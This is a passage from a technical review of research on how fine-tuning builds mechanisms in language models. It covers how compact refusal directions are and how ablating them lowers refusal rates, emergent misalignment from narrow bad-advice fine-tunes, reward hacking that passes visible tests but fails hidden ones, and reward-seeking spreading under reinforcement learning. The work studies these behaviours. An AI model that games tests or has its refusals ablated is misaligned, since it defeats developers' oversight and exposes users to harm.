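The same model's representation of moral content formed much earlier. Reblitz-Richardson measured it as a three-dimensional subspace that separates moral from neutral text. Its similarity to its fully pretrained form was already 0.869 at step 1,000 and reached 0.999 by the end of pretraining. SFT then rotated it by about 40 degrees, to a similarity of 0.757, and DPO and reinforcement learning left it there. If SFT had only rotated the refusal precursor by the same angle, the similarity would have been about 0.76 instead of 0.155, so most of the refusal direction appears to be new. Patching experiments on 42 pairs of requests suggest that it still takes input from an existing representation of harm. That would make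 refusal partly a small addition to existing mechanisms, like the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found in their letter-counting models.

Compactness can also change within a single fine-tuning run. Labunets trained the final OLMo-2 model to refuse 40 ordinary chemistry questions and repeated the ablation at successive steps. The effect was largest around the time the model first reached its maximum refusal rate and then declined, so a researcher could judge the mechanism compact at one step but not at another. At its peak, ablation lowered the refusal rate by 55 percentage points in a run with eight different refusal openings and 37.5 points in a run with 16. Labunets compared models at the first checkpoint where they refused at least 60% of the questions, which is close to the peak, so the differences between them may not hold later in training.

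### What the first gradient step predicts

Nadaf tested how much of emergent misalignment can be predicted from the first fine-tuning update. The experiment used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and test prompts unrelated to the training data. Each prompt $i$ had a misaligned answer and an aligned answer of similar length. The margin $\mathcal M_i$ is the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one.

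The Adam optimiser's first step divides each entry of the gradient by its own size, which leaves only the sign. For a dataset $D$ with loss $L_D$ and starting weights $\theta_0$, the step direction and the score for prompt $i$ are

$$u_D = -\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla L_D(\theta_0)\bigr), \qquad R_i = \nabla \mathcal M_i(\theta_0)\cdot u_D.$$

A positive $R_i$ means the first step makes the misaligned answer more likely relative to the aligned one. Calculating it requires gradients at the starting weights but no training.

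Nadaf then fine-tuned the model and measured the margins at six checkpoints. The first-step scores correlated with the actual movement of the margins at 0.77 to 0.80. If one prompt's score was higher than another's by a million, its margin had on average moved 1.57 further by step 20 and 1.60 further by step 375. The differences between prompts that the scores predicted had therefore almost reached their final size after 20 steps.

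This forecast mostly predicts which prompts are movable, not which dataset the model was trained on. Across 75 groups of prompts, the scores for insecure code and for the teaching version of the same code had a correlation of 0.99. Insecure code scored higher in 69% of the groups, but the difference was about 7% of the score the two datasets shared. A first training step on ordinary harmless chat pushed the margins toward misaligned answers slightly more than a first step on insecure code did, so a positive score doesn't indicate that a dataset is harmful.

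The scores seem to reflect the starting model more than the fine-tuning that follows. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues could predict alignment after harmful fine-tuning even from the internal states of the pretrained model, which had not had any chat training.

### Does the inside change before the behaviour?

*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the timing of internal and external change. Persistent homology describes the shape of a cloud of points. Researchers connect all points closer than some distance, gradually increase that distance, and record the distances at which clusters merge and loops appear and fill in. In this study, each point was a model's internal state at the last token of a prompt.

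Malhotra and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on helpful answers, harmless answers or a mixture of the two. Early in training, they saved a checkpoint every five steps. They measured how much the shape of the cloud and the model's next-token probabilities changed between successive checkpoints.

They report the timing of both peaks for nine runs in three of the models. The internal change peaked one checkpoint before the output change in five runs and at the same checkpoint in the other four. One checkpoint was the smallest lead the experiment could detect, so the results are stronger evidence that the internal change doesn't lag behind the output change than that it comes first.

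The gap looks larger with a coarser measure of behaviour. Three of the four models were base models, and they refused only about 2 to 3% of harmful prompts throughout fine-tuning, even as their internal states reorganised. Their next-token probabilities did change, so the refusal rate did not reflect a real change in behaviour.

In three models trained with three seeds each, Malhotra and colleagues could not distinguish the helpful, harmless and mixed runs during the early burst of reorganisation. The runs differed mainly toward the end of training. As with Nadaf's first-step scores, the earliest changes reflected the starting model more than the training data. Malhotra and colleagues did not intervene on the internal states, so the reorganisation they measured may not have caused the outputs to change.

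Researchers have not yet found a reliable internal sign of when emergent misalignment begins. Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that a small LoRA update changed direction abruptly as the model became misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* looked for this change in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct at five-step intervals, comparing the direction the LoRA vectors had just moved with the direction they moved next. It found a spike near step 200 in the first round of training on bad financial advice, but the spike did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers, and it did not recur when the model was realigned and then misaligned again.

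### Circuits that move after the behaviour is learned

Pretraining offers a more detailed record, because the developers of some open models have released dozens of checkpoints. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, to study how it handles ambiguous words such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". After 1.4% of training, its performance was still poor but already close to its final level. Two attention heads in layer 3 contributed to this performance. Disabling the first did more damage early in training, and disabling the second did more damage later, a shift that Rivière and Trott call "passing the baton".

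*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a similar handover in Pythia-1B. The model learned early to match verbs to singular or plural subjects. At first, a head in layer 15 was the main carrier of information about the subject's number, but a head in layer 13 later took over. After the model had learned the behaviour, the number of neurons in the circuit that respond to the subject also fell, so by that count the mechanism became more compact. Someone who used an early checkpoint to choose which head to remove from the final model would have picked the wrong one.

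Other circuits keep the heads that join early. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) searched OLMo 1B after 0.3% of pretraining and already found two of the three induction heads in the final circuit. The remaining heads in such circuits tended to join later, but many stayed near the study's cutoff, so some of the apparent delay may depend on where the cutoff was set.

Further training can also disrupt a circuit that seemed settled. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued pretraining a one-billion-parameter Llama model on text similar to its original data, and extracted the circuit for recalling facts after each epoch (one pass through the data). Overlap with the original circuit dropped sharply in the first epoch and kept falling. Noise in the circuit search may account for part of the initial drop, but would not explain the continued decline.

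### Forecasting the final circuit

Some developers save effort by fine-tuning only the components that matter most for a task, which they usually identify before training. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this selection is out of date by the time training ends. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) instead tries to predict which components will matter later.

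Their method begins with a very small fine-tune that uses 1% of the data and 1% of the normal learning rate. This changes the weights by $\Delta\theta$. The method then assumes that full training would continue in the same direction for $K$ times that distance. If $E$ is a component's estimated causal effect on the task and $S$ is the gradient of $E$ with respect to the weights, the forecast is

$$E_{\text{final}} \approx E(\theta_0) + \tfrac12\bigl[S(\theta_0) + S(\theta_0 + K\Delta\theta)\bigr]\cdot K\Delta\theta.$$

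This averages the gradients at the start and at the projected end, and multiplies the result by the projected change in the weights. The best values of $K$ were between 10 and 80 for tasks the original model could hardly do, and below 10 for tasks it could already do fairly well.

Chen, Zhu and Wang compared the 50 highest-ranked components with the top 50 in a fully fine-tuned Mistral-7B:

| Source of the ranking | Repeated sequences | Choosing "he" or "she" | Naming the recipient | Completing code documentation |
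|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22% | 18% | 20% | 24% |
| After the small fine-tune | 18% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Forecast | 28% | 36% | 32% | 28% |

The rankings covered more than 2,000 components, so a random selection of 50 would match at most about 2.5% of the final top 50. Even the original model's ranking did much better than chance. The forecast did better still, but it missed about two thirds of the final list.

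These figures probably make the mechanism look less predictable than it is. By the study's estimates, the top ten components accounted for nearly 90% of the total effect, so the other 40 had small effects and could easily change rank. Prakash and colleagues tested function instead of rank, and found that the original entity-tracking circuit still accounted for most of the model's performance on the task after fine-tuning.

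A ranking can also be useful without matching the final circuit. When fine-tuning could change only the top-ranked 20% of neurons, accuracy on arithmetic was 56% with the original model's ranking, 87% with the ranking after the small fine-tune, and 99% with the forecast. Choosing the neurons at random gave 44%. Yet across the four tasks in the table, the ranking after the small fine-tune was on average no closer to the final ranking than the original model's ranking was.

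Forecasts of later weights from early ones may be limited by the assumption that weights follow a straight path. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's path through training. The line typically explained about 80% of the variation under RLVR but only about 40% under SFT from the same base model. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) examined the dominant part of each weight matrix's update and found that a straight line explained over 98% of its growth in most matrices, which made it possible to predict later weights from early ones.

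Even if we can predict how a model's weights will change, we may not be able to predict its mechanism. Suppose a model refuses when an internal total exceeds 5, and training raises that total from 0 by 1 every 100 steps. The total grows steadily, but the model starts refusing only after step 500. If the total depends on one direction until a second starts contributing at step 600, a checkpoint from step 550 would show only the first direction and miss the one that later acts as a backup.

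An early checkpoint therefore predicts where a mechanism lies better than how compact it will be. In OLMo-2, the refusal direction at the SFT checkpoint was nearly the final one, but fewer refusals depended on it than in the final model. In Labunets' fine-tuning runs, the effect peaked partway through and was smaller later. Finding out how easily refusal can be switched off in a finished model requires repeating the ablation on that model.

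## How does the training data shape the mechanism?

In Labunets' fine-tuning runs, ablating one direction lowered the refusal rate less when the training refusals had 16 different openings than when they had eight. The runs used the same starting model and questions, so the wording of the answers is the most likely cause.

One hypothesis that would explain this is that whatever the training examples have in common becomes the compact part of the mechanism. Suppose each of $N$ examples pushes the model's internal state a distance $c$ along a direction that all the examples share, and a distance $s$ along a perpendicular direction of its own. The matrix with one push per row has stable rank

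$$\mathrm{sr} = \frac{N(c^2+s^2)}{Nc^2+s^2}.$$

With 80 examples and shared and individual pushes of equal strength ($c = s$), the stable rank is 1.98, close to the minimum of 1, because only the shared pushes add up. If each individual push is three times as strong as the shared one, the stable rank is about 9. The hypothesis is easiest to check for refusals, where the shared content can be as simple as the first word.

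### Why identical openings push the same way

Let $h$ be the internal state in the last layer just before the model writes the first token of its answer. The model scores each token $k$ in its vocabulary by comparing $h$ with that token's vector $w_k$, and converts the scores to probabilities $p_k$. If the training answer begins with token $r$, the loss on that token is $-\log p_r$. Its gradient with respect to $h$ is

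$$\nabla_h \mathcal L = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_r.$$

Gradient descent pulls $h$ toward $w_r$, the vector of the token the model should have written, and pushes it away from the average of all token vectors, weighted by the probability the model currently assigns to each token. If every refusal in the dataset begins with "I", every example pulls $h$ toward the same vector, but if some begin with "I", others with "Unfortunately" and others with "That", each group pulls it toward a different one.

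Training changes the weights, not $h$ directly, so this gradient is only a guide to what happens inside the model. Labunets therefore applied one very small training step per example to the finished OLMo-2 chat model and measured how the internal state moved. At layer 7, steps on refusals moved the state along the refusal direction, while steps on random English words or on the answers the model gave after ablation moved it the opposite way. Over seven sets of prompts, the main axis of movement had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction, ignoring sign.

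The first token therefore accounts for a substantial part of the refusal direction, but not all of it. Later tokens may add other directions, but Labunets computed the losses on the first token only. The model also had a refusal direction before these steps, so the experiment can't show that the model's original training created the direction this way.

### The stable rank of a set of refusals

Labunets proved a simple formula for how concentrated a set of openings is. Take a matrix $E$ with one row per training example and one column per token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of the token that opens the refusal and 0 everywhere else. If token $k$ opens $c_k$ of the $N$ refusals, then $E^\top E$ is a diagonal matrix with the counts $c_k$ on its diagonal. The singular values of $E$ are therefore $\sqrt{c_k}$. Their squares add up to $N$, and the largest square is the largest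 count, so

$$\mathrm{sr}(E) = \frac{N}{\max_k c_k}.$$

For 80 refusals this gives:

| How the 80 refusals begin | Largest count | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| All with the same token | 80 | 1 |
| Three tokens, used 40, 20 and 20 times | 40 | 2 |
| Eight tokens, used 10 times each | 10 | 8 |
| Eight tokens, one used 66 times and the rest twice each | 66 | 1.2 |

The last two rows have the same number of openings but very different stable ranks. If most refusals in a dataset begin with "I'm sorry", adding a few unusual ones would hardly change the result, because only the share of the most common opening matters.

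The formula describes only the target answers, but the gradient also depends on the model's predictions. Suppose the model is certain to open all 80 answers with "Sure", and the training refusals use $m$ other openings equally often. Each example pushes the model away from "Sure" and toward that refusal's opening. Before multiplication by the token vectors, the gradients have a stable rank of $2m/(m+1)$, which is 1 for one opening, 1.78 for eight and 1.88 for 16. More varied openings never raise it to 2, because all the examples share the push away from "Sure".

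Labunets found a similar plateau. Labunets took 80 harmful prompts that the OLMo-2 chat model refused with an answer beginning "I", paired them with refusals drawn from a pool of one to 16 openings, and calculated the gradients without training the model. The gradients' stable rank rose with the number of openings but soon levelled off in the last layer. Across the nine settings, it was 1.93 to 2.47 times as high at layer 7 as at layer 15. Ablating the refusal direction works best at layers 7 to 10 in this model, so the greater variety in the gradients reaches the layers where it could affect refusal.

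### Fine-tuning on varied refusals

A gradient with a higher stable rank doesn't prove that the trained model will be harder to change. Labunets first looked for a connection without any training, using nine sets of 80 harmful prompts and their refusals from an existing dataset. The refusals in each set began in anywhere from one to 16 different ways. Sets with more openings produced internal states with a higher stable rank, and ablating one direction removed slightly fewer of the model's refusals to them. But prompts that call for different openings may also differ in subject, and the model was the same throughout, so this experiment is better evidence about the prompts than about the effect of training.

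The fine-tuning experiment avoids that problem by keeping the prompts fixed. Labunets took 40 chemistry questions that the OLMo-2 chat model normally answered and made five datasets by pairing them with refusals that used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, spread as evenly as possible. By the formula above, the datasets had target stable ranks of 1, 4, 8, 10 and 13.3. Labunets fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each dataset and compared the copies at the first checkpoint where they refused at least 60% of the questions.

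As the number of openings increased, the stable rank of the internal states rose, most clearly in the middle and late layers, and ablating a single direction lowered the refusal rate by less. This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because the datasets were designed to differ only in how much their answers had in common.

The copies needed different numbers of training steps to reach 60%, which limits the comparison. Labunets again tested each refusal direction on the prompts used to calculate it, and ablated only one direction at a time. A model that keeps refusing after one ablation might stop after three, so the mechanism produced by the more varied datasets was less compact but not necessarily very diffuse. Stable rank also can't be the only factor, since the released SFT and DPO checkpoints of OLMo-2 had similar stable ranks but ablation removed different shares of their refusals.

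### Mixing in unrelated text

Training examples can share a subject as well as an opening. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) examines 33 narrow fine-tunes of seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some were trained on synthetic documents that taught them false facts, such as that cakes should be baked at 450 °F. Others were trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice and showed emergent misalignment.

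Minder and colleagues ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and averaged the difference between their internal states at each of the first five tokens. Although the text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, the average difference revealed what the fine-tuning was about. In a model trained on risky financial advice, the difference translated into words such as "stocks", "investments" and "high". An AI agent that saw these results identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only question the models, even with ten times as many questions.

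Their explanation is close to the shared-content hypothesis. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by shifting its internal state toward baking all the time, without first checking what the text is about. To test whether the shift has this effect, they undid it along the average difference. If $\hat\delta$ is that difference scaled to length 1, the edited state is

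$$\tilde h = h_{\text{tuned}} - \hat\delta\,\hat\delta^\top\bigl(h_{\text{tuned}} - h_{\text{original}}\bigr).$$

In models trained on false facts, removing the shift raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents, so the shift helped the models predict them. On ordinary web text, removing it lowered the loss in a Qwen and a Llama model, which suggests that the shift was a form of overfitting. In a small Gemma model, removing it raised the loss on web text slightly, but so did edits along control directions, which were taken from differences between the original model's states at random tokens. The control edits otherwise had effects close to zero.

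Minder and colleagues then made the training data less uniform by adding up to 80,000 pieces of ordinary text to the 40,000 documents containing a false fact. With all 80,000 added, undoing the shift raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents by roughly half as much as before. A constant shift toward baking would help with only one text in three, so the model gains less from it. The models trained on this mixture had also trained for three times as many steps, which should have made them more sensitive to undoing the shift, so the comparison probably understates the effect of adding ordinary text.

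Adding even one piece of ordinary text for every ten documents made the documents' subject much harder to read from the activations. In Llama, this removed the readable trace almost completely, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This drop in learning was much smaller in Qwen and Gemma, so in those two models the compact shift seems to encode the subject of the documents more than the facts in them.

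The same holds for emergent misalignment. Minder and colleagues retrained models on bad medical, financial and sports advice with ordinary chat data mixed in. The mixing shrank the compact trace that the examples had created by sharing a subject, but the models remained misaligned, and the choice of subject affected the misalignment rate far more than the mixing did. The trace was therefore not what made the models misaligned.

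This conflicts with experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, in which mixing in a little random harmless data removed most of the misaligned answers to general questions. The two studies used different harmful and harmless data, and it isn't clear which difference matters. A developer can't assume that mixing in harmless data will prevent misalignment, or that a weaker trace means the mixing has worked.

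Removing the shift during training was less effective than changing the data. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned models on false facts while ablating the five average differences on every forward pass, much as Nadaf ablated the persona subspace. This reduced the readable trace only modestly. Training seems to have encoded the subject along other directions, as one would expect if the data caused the encoding and it did not depend on those particular directions.

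Minder and colleagues checked three models that had been through ordinary chat training, whose examples cover many subjects, and found little or no trace of this kind. Much research on emergent misalignment uses narrow fine-tunes, so it may find more compact mechanisms than a developer's full training would produce.

### Spreading bad advice over several fields

Examples from several different fields can still all show a reckless adviser, so the hypothesis predicts a more general and less field-specific change. Nadaf tested the behavioural half of this prediction in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, keeping the total amount of bad data at about 230,000 tokens and varying whether it came from one field or several, up to all four of code, medicine, finance and sport.

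Splitting the bad advice among four fields might dilute broad misalignment if the misalignment is a side effect of learning each narrow task. But if the model instead learns what kind of speaker would write such answers, splitting the data might strengthen the misalignment, because bad advice in four fields is better evidence of a bad speaker than the same amount in one.

Nadaf measured how much fine-tuning raised the log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions, in nats (units of natural logarithm). Two models serve as comparisons for the model trained on all four fields. The first is a merged model, made by adding together the LoRA updates from four separate single-field fine-tunes, which shows the combined effect of the four fields when they are not learned together. The second was trained on the same amount of harmless data from four fields. The last row's figure for aligned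 answers follows from Nadaf's other results.

| Model | Rise for misaligned answers | Rise for aligned answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on bad data from four fields | 128.2 | 83.9 | 44.3 |
| Four single-field updates merged | 115.6 | 62.1 | 53.5 |
| Trained on harmless data from four fields | 115.2 | about 77 | about 38 |

Training on the four fields together made misaligned answers more likely than merging them did, by about 12.6 nats (95% interval 9.3 to 16.0). Nadaf had chosen this measure in advance, but the difference was far below the 44 nats Nadaf had set as the threshold for a large effect. The result also reverses when misaligned answers are measured relative to aligned ones, because their relative gain was 9.2 nats smaller in the jointly trained model than in the merged one. Nadaf could not explain why fine-tuning made both kinds of answer more likely.

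The models' written answers are also inconclusive. The judge rated 26.9% of answers misaligned after training on four fields and an average of 15.4% after training on one, but a difference this large could easily be chance ($p = 0.15$). A model trained on only code and finance reached 41.0%. The harmless four-field mixture produced just 1.0%, so variety alone does not cause misalignment.

Spreading the bad data over more fields did not visibly dilute its effect, and may have strengthened it. This fits the hypothesis but supports it only weakly, because Nadaf did not compare how compact the mechanisms were. The next step is to ablate the persona subspace in the four-field model and in the single-field models. If a shared character becomes the compact part, ablation should remove a larger share of the misalignment in the four-field model than in the single-field models.

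### When the shared content is the system prompt

A fine-tuning dataset often has the same system prompt in every example. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied when a behaviour learned under one system prompt also appears under others. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with users' wrong solutions, and reward hacking, which here means writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. They used 15 system prompts for each behaviour, producing 120 fine-tuned models.

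Zhao and colleagues define a behaviour's narrowness as its rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts. Behaviours learned under "You are a helpful assistant" tended to spread to other prompts, while those learned under unusual personas often did not. To predict how narrow a behaviour would be, they measured how far each system prompt moved the original model's internal state. They averaged the state at the last input token over 10,000 web texts, with and without the system prompt, and calculated the cosine distance between the two averages. Prompts that moved the state further tended to produce narrower behaviours, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama.

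Zhao and colleagues then used activation patching to show which token positions carry the behaviour. They ran a fine-tuned model and replaced its internal state at one layer with the original model's state on the same input. They replaced it either at the positions of the system prompt and the marker that opens the user's turn, or at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The assistant marker comes after the user's message and is the same under every system prompt.

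The goblin models with narrow behaviour depended mainly on the system-prompt positions. Patching those positions greatly reduced mentions of goblins, while patching the assistant marker did little. The model trained under "You are a helpful assistant", which had broad behaviour, showed the opposite pattern. Most of the reward-hacking models depended more on the assistant marker, but those with narrower behaviour depended more on the system prompt. Patching had the largest effects in the middle layers.

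The hypothesis doesn't fully explain these results, because every example in a given dataset had the same system prompt and the same assistant marker, yet one model relied on the prompt and another on the marker. The difference must also depend on the starting model. If a persona prompt strongly changes the model's internal state, training can attach the behaviour to that change, much as the stronger signal got the larger weight in the earlier example with a general and a medical signal. A generic prompt barely changes the state, so training attaches the behaviour to something present in every conversation, such as the assistant marker.

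Zhao and colleagues tested this by changing the starting model. Before teaching a behaviour under a prompt called "Playful Mentor", they trained the model to answer generic web text under that prompt as it would under another prompt. They also included a control in which neither prompt was Playful Mentor:

| Preliminary training | Distance of Playful Mentor from default | Narrowness: goblins | Narrowness: agreeing with users | Narrowness: reward hacking |
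|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful Mentor answers like the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful Mentor answers like "Amnesiac" | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Playful Mentor answers like "Competitor" | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Control: "Echo" answers like "Amnesiac" | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Moving the prompt's effect close to the default made all three behaviours broader, even though their training data was the same. The change was modest for goblins, and in the control, agreement with users became broader although the distance from the default hardly changed. Distance is therefore a rough predictor of breadth, which is how Zhao and colleagues present it.

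Additional data can also separate two features that the training examples share. Zhao and colleagues taught Qwen to mention goblins when the system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", and added answers that the original model gave without a system prompt. The assistant marker appeared in both kinds of example, but the goblins appeared only with the system prompt. Mentions of goblins fell from 39.4% to 4.0% under other prompts and rose from 56.0% to 62.7% under the training prompt. Reward hacking under other prompts fell from 69.5% to 9.2%. In online reinforcement learning, a penalty for changing the model's default answers kept reward hacking at or below 0.2% under all four prompts tested, compared with 42 to 55% without the penalty.

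The mixed-in answers suggest a more precise version of the hypothesis, that the behaviour attaches to whatever distinguishes the examples that show it from those that don't. Without contrasting examples, many features fit equally well, and which one the behaviour attaches to depends on how strong each signal already is in the model. This would also explain why the constant shift weakened when Minder and colleagues added ordinary text to the training data, since the shift no longer fitted all the data.

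The wording of a prompt may matter as well as its consistency. Nadaf added a prompt that made the bad behaviour unsurprising, and therefore weaker evidence of the speaker's character. The first training step pushed the model less toward broad misalignment as a result. A scrambled prompt of the same length had only about a tenth of the effect, so most of the effect came from the prompt's meaning. Nadaf did not finish these training runs, and the misalignment might still appear when a prompt resembles the training context, as it did in Dubiński and colleagues' models.

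Zhao and colleagues' patching experiments replaced the whole internal state at a few positions. This shows where in the text the behaviour depends on fine-tuning, but not whether it depends on one direction or 50 at those positions, so none of the experiments measured compactness itself.

### How much does the dataset matter within one model?

Comparing very different tasks shows how much the effect of training data depends on where in the network it is measured. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks: refusing harmful requests, judging whether one sentence follows from another, solving arithmetic word problems, and calling software tools. Chopra then measured how each copy's internal states had changed on test examples from its own task, subtracted the average change, and calculated the share of the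 remaining variation that lay along the strongest direction. The reciprocal of that share is the stable rank of these changes.

| Task | Strongest direction's share, layer 7 | Stable rank, layer 7 | Strongest direction's share, layer 22 | Stable rank, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 89.3% | 1.1 | 20.3% | 4.9 |
| Sentence inference | 78.7% | 1.3 | 32.6% | 3.1 |
| Tool calling | 74.8% | 1.3 | 17.7% | 5.6 |
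| Arithmetic word problems | 68.0% | 1.5 | 17.2% | 5.8 |

The dataset affected how concentrated the change was, but the layer affected it more. At layer 7, refusal training produced the most concentrated change, as one might expect if refusals resemble each other more than arithmetic solutions do. At layer 22, sentence inference training produced the most concentrated change, so how datasets compare depends on the layer.

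These figures can't test the shared-content hypothesis directly. Chopra subtracted the average change before looking for the strongest direction, which removes the constant shift that Minder and colleagues studied. The strongest direction therefore reflects only how the changes differ from token to token, and a few tokens with unusually large changes could make one direction dominant. The tool-calling model was also trained on only 50 examples, compared with 2,000 for each of the others. Chopra did not ablate the strongest direction in the fine-tuned models to see whether the new behaviour disappeared.

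The evidence that shared content makes a mechanism compact therefore comes mainly from Labunets' refusal experiments in a single small model. Studies of emergent misalignment have shown that data can change how far a behaviour spreads and how visible its subject is in the activations. They have not yet shown that more uniform bad advice makes the misalignment itself easier to switch off.

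## Do supervised, preference and reinforcement training build different mechanisms?

Training data changes a model only through a loss, so the same prompts can produce different updates under different losses. If some losses reliably produced compact mechanisms and others diffuse ones, a developer could predict from the training recipe how easily someone could switch off a model's refusals. One hypothesis is that SFT concentrates refusal in a few components, while RLHF spreads it through the network.

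### What each loss rewards

SFT pushes the model toward every token of the training answer, however unlikely the model was to write it. Preference optimisation depends on a comparison instead. For a prompt $x$ with a better answer $y^+$ and a worse answer $y^-$, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

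Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a scale factor. The loss depends only on how the two answers differ. If both begin with "I understand", those words contribute equally to the two halves of $m$, so the loss doesn't push the model toward or away from them.

Suppose instead that the better answer begins with token $r$ and the worse one with token $s$. The two log-probabilities contain the same normalising term, which cancels and leaves

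$$\log p_r - \log p_s = (w_r - w_s)^\top h.$$

DPO therefore pushes the last-layer state $h$ along $w_r - w_s$. SFT pushes it toward $w_r$ and away from the average of all token vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. If the model was certain to start its answer with $s$, that average is $w_s$, and the two losses push in the same direction. So there is no reason, based on the first token, to expect DPO to make refusal more diffuse than SFT does. Later tokens could matter more, because SFT reinforces everything about the better answer, while DPO's pushes largely cancel for features both answers share, such as a formal style.

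ORPO adds a comparison to the SFT loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal L_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}(y^+)}{\mathrm{odds}(y^-)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)},$$

where $P(y)$ is the answer's probability, adjusted for its length. With a small $\lambda$, ORPO stays close to SFT.

Online reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it samples itself, instead of giving it a fixed answer to copy. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common version, samples several answers to each prompt and scores each one by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If two of eight sampled answers are refusals and only refusals earn a reward of 1, each refusal scores +1.73 and each of the others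 −0.58. If none of the eight is a refusal, every score is zero, and the model learns nothing about refusing from that prompt.

### Selection among the model's own answers

Online reinforcement learning thus reweights answers that the model already gives. In an idealised version, each step multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that grows with its reward and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a model answers a harmful prompt in four ways, and only refusals earn a reward:

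| Answer | Share before training | Reward | Share after long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal that mentions the danger | 30% | 1 | 60% |
| Curt refusal | 20% | 1 | 40% |
| Help, with a mention of the danger | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| Help without comment | 40% | 0 | 0% |

The two kinds of refusal keep their ratio of three to two because they earn the same reward. SFT on curt refusals would raise only the curt ones. The share of answers that mention the danger also grows, from 40% to 60%, although the reward ignores it. For a small step of size $\eta$, the change in the average of any trait $z$ is

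$$\Delta \bar z \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(z, r),$$

a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In the table, the covariance at the start is $0.3 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.1$, so the trait spreads.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) checked this equation by using GRPO to train a policy that was a table of probabilities. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action. A trait with no effect on the reward rose when it was positively correlated with that quality and fell when it was negatively correlated, and the equation closely matched both changes. A trait that no action displayed could not change. The paper also applies the equation to small language models, using traits defined on activations as well as on text.

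One possible activation trait is how far a model's state points along the refusal direction. If refusals receive the same reward whether they rely on this direction or on a backup, the starting model's mix of the two should persist. Online reinforcement learning would then mostly preserve the starting model's compactness. This is a conjecture, and it may fail because answers share weights, so making one more likely changes the others too.

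*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a broader framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of compute, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what earns reward and doing that. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can start out rarer and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough.

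This resembles the hypothesis that what the training examples share becomes the compact part of the mechanism. The more the environments differ, the less they share besides giving a reward. But the framework and the forum post are both about which strategies spread, and a strategy could spread through all of a model's answers whether its mechanism was compact or diffuse.

### Three ways of teaching refusal

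The most detailed comparison of training methods is the refusal study by Nguyen and colleagues. They trained every weight of the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B separately with SFT, ORPO and reasoning-augmented SFT, in which the training answers include reasoning about whether the request is safe. Both SFT versions used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO, which needed a rejected answer for each prompt, used 11,179 prompts, so its data was not identical. They left out online methods because answers and rewards that change during training would have confounded the comparison.

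The nine resulting models did not behave alike:

| Model | Training | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama | Reasoning SFT | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma | Reasoning SFT | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
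| Gemma | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen | Reasoning SFT | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

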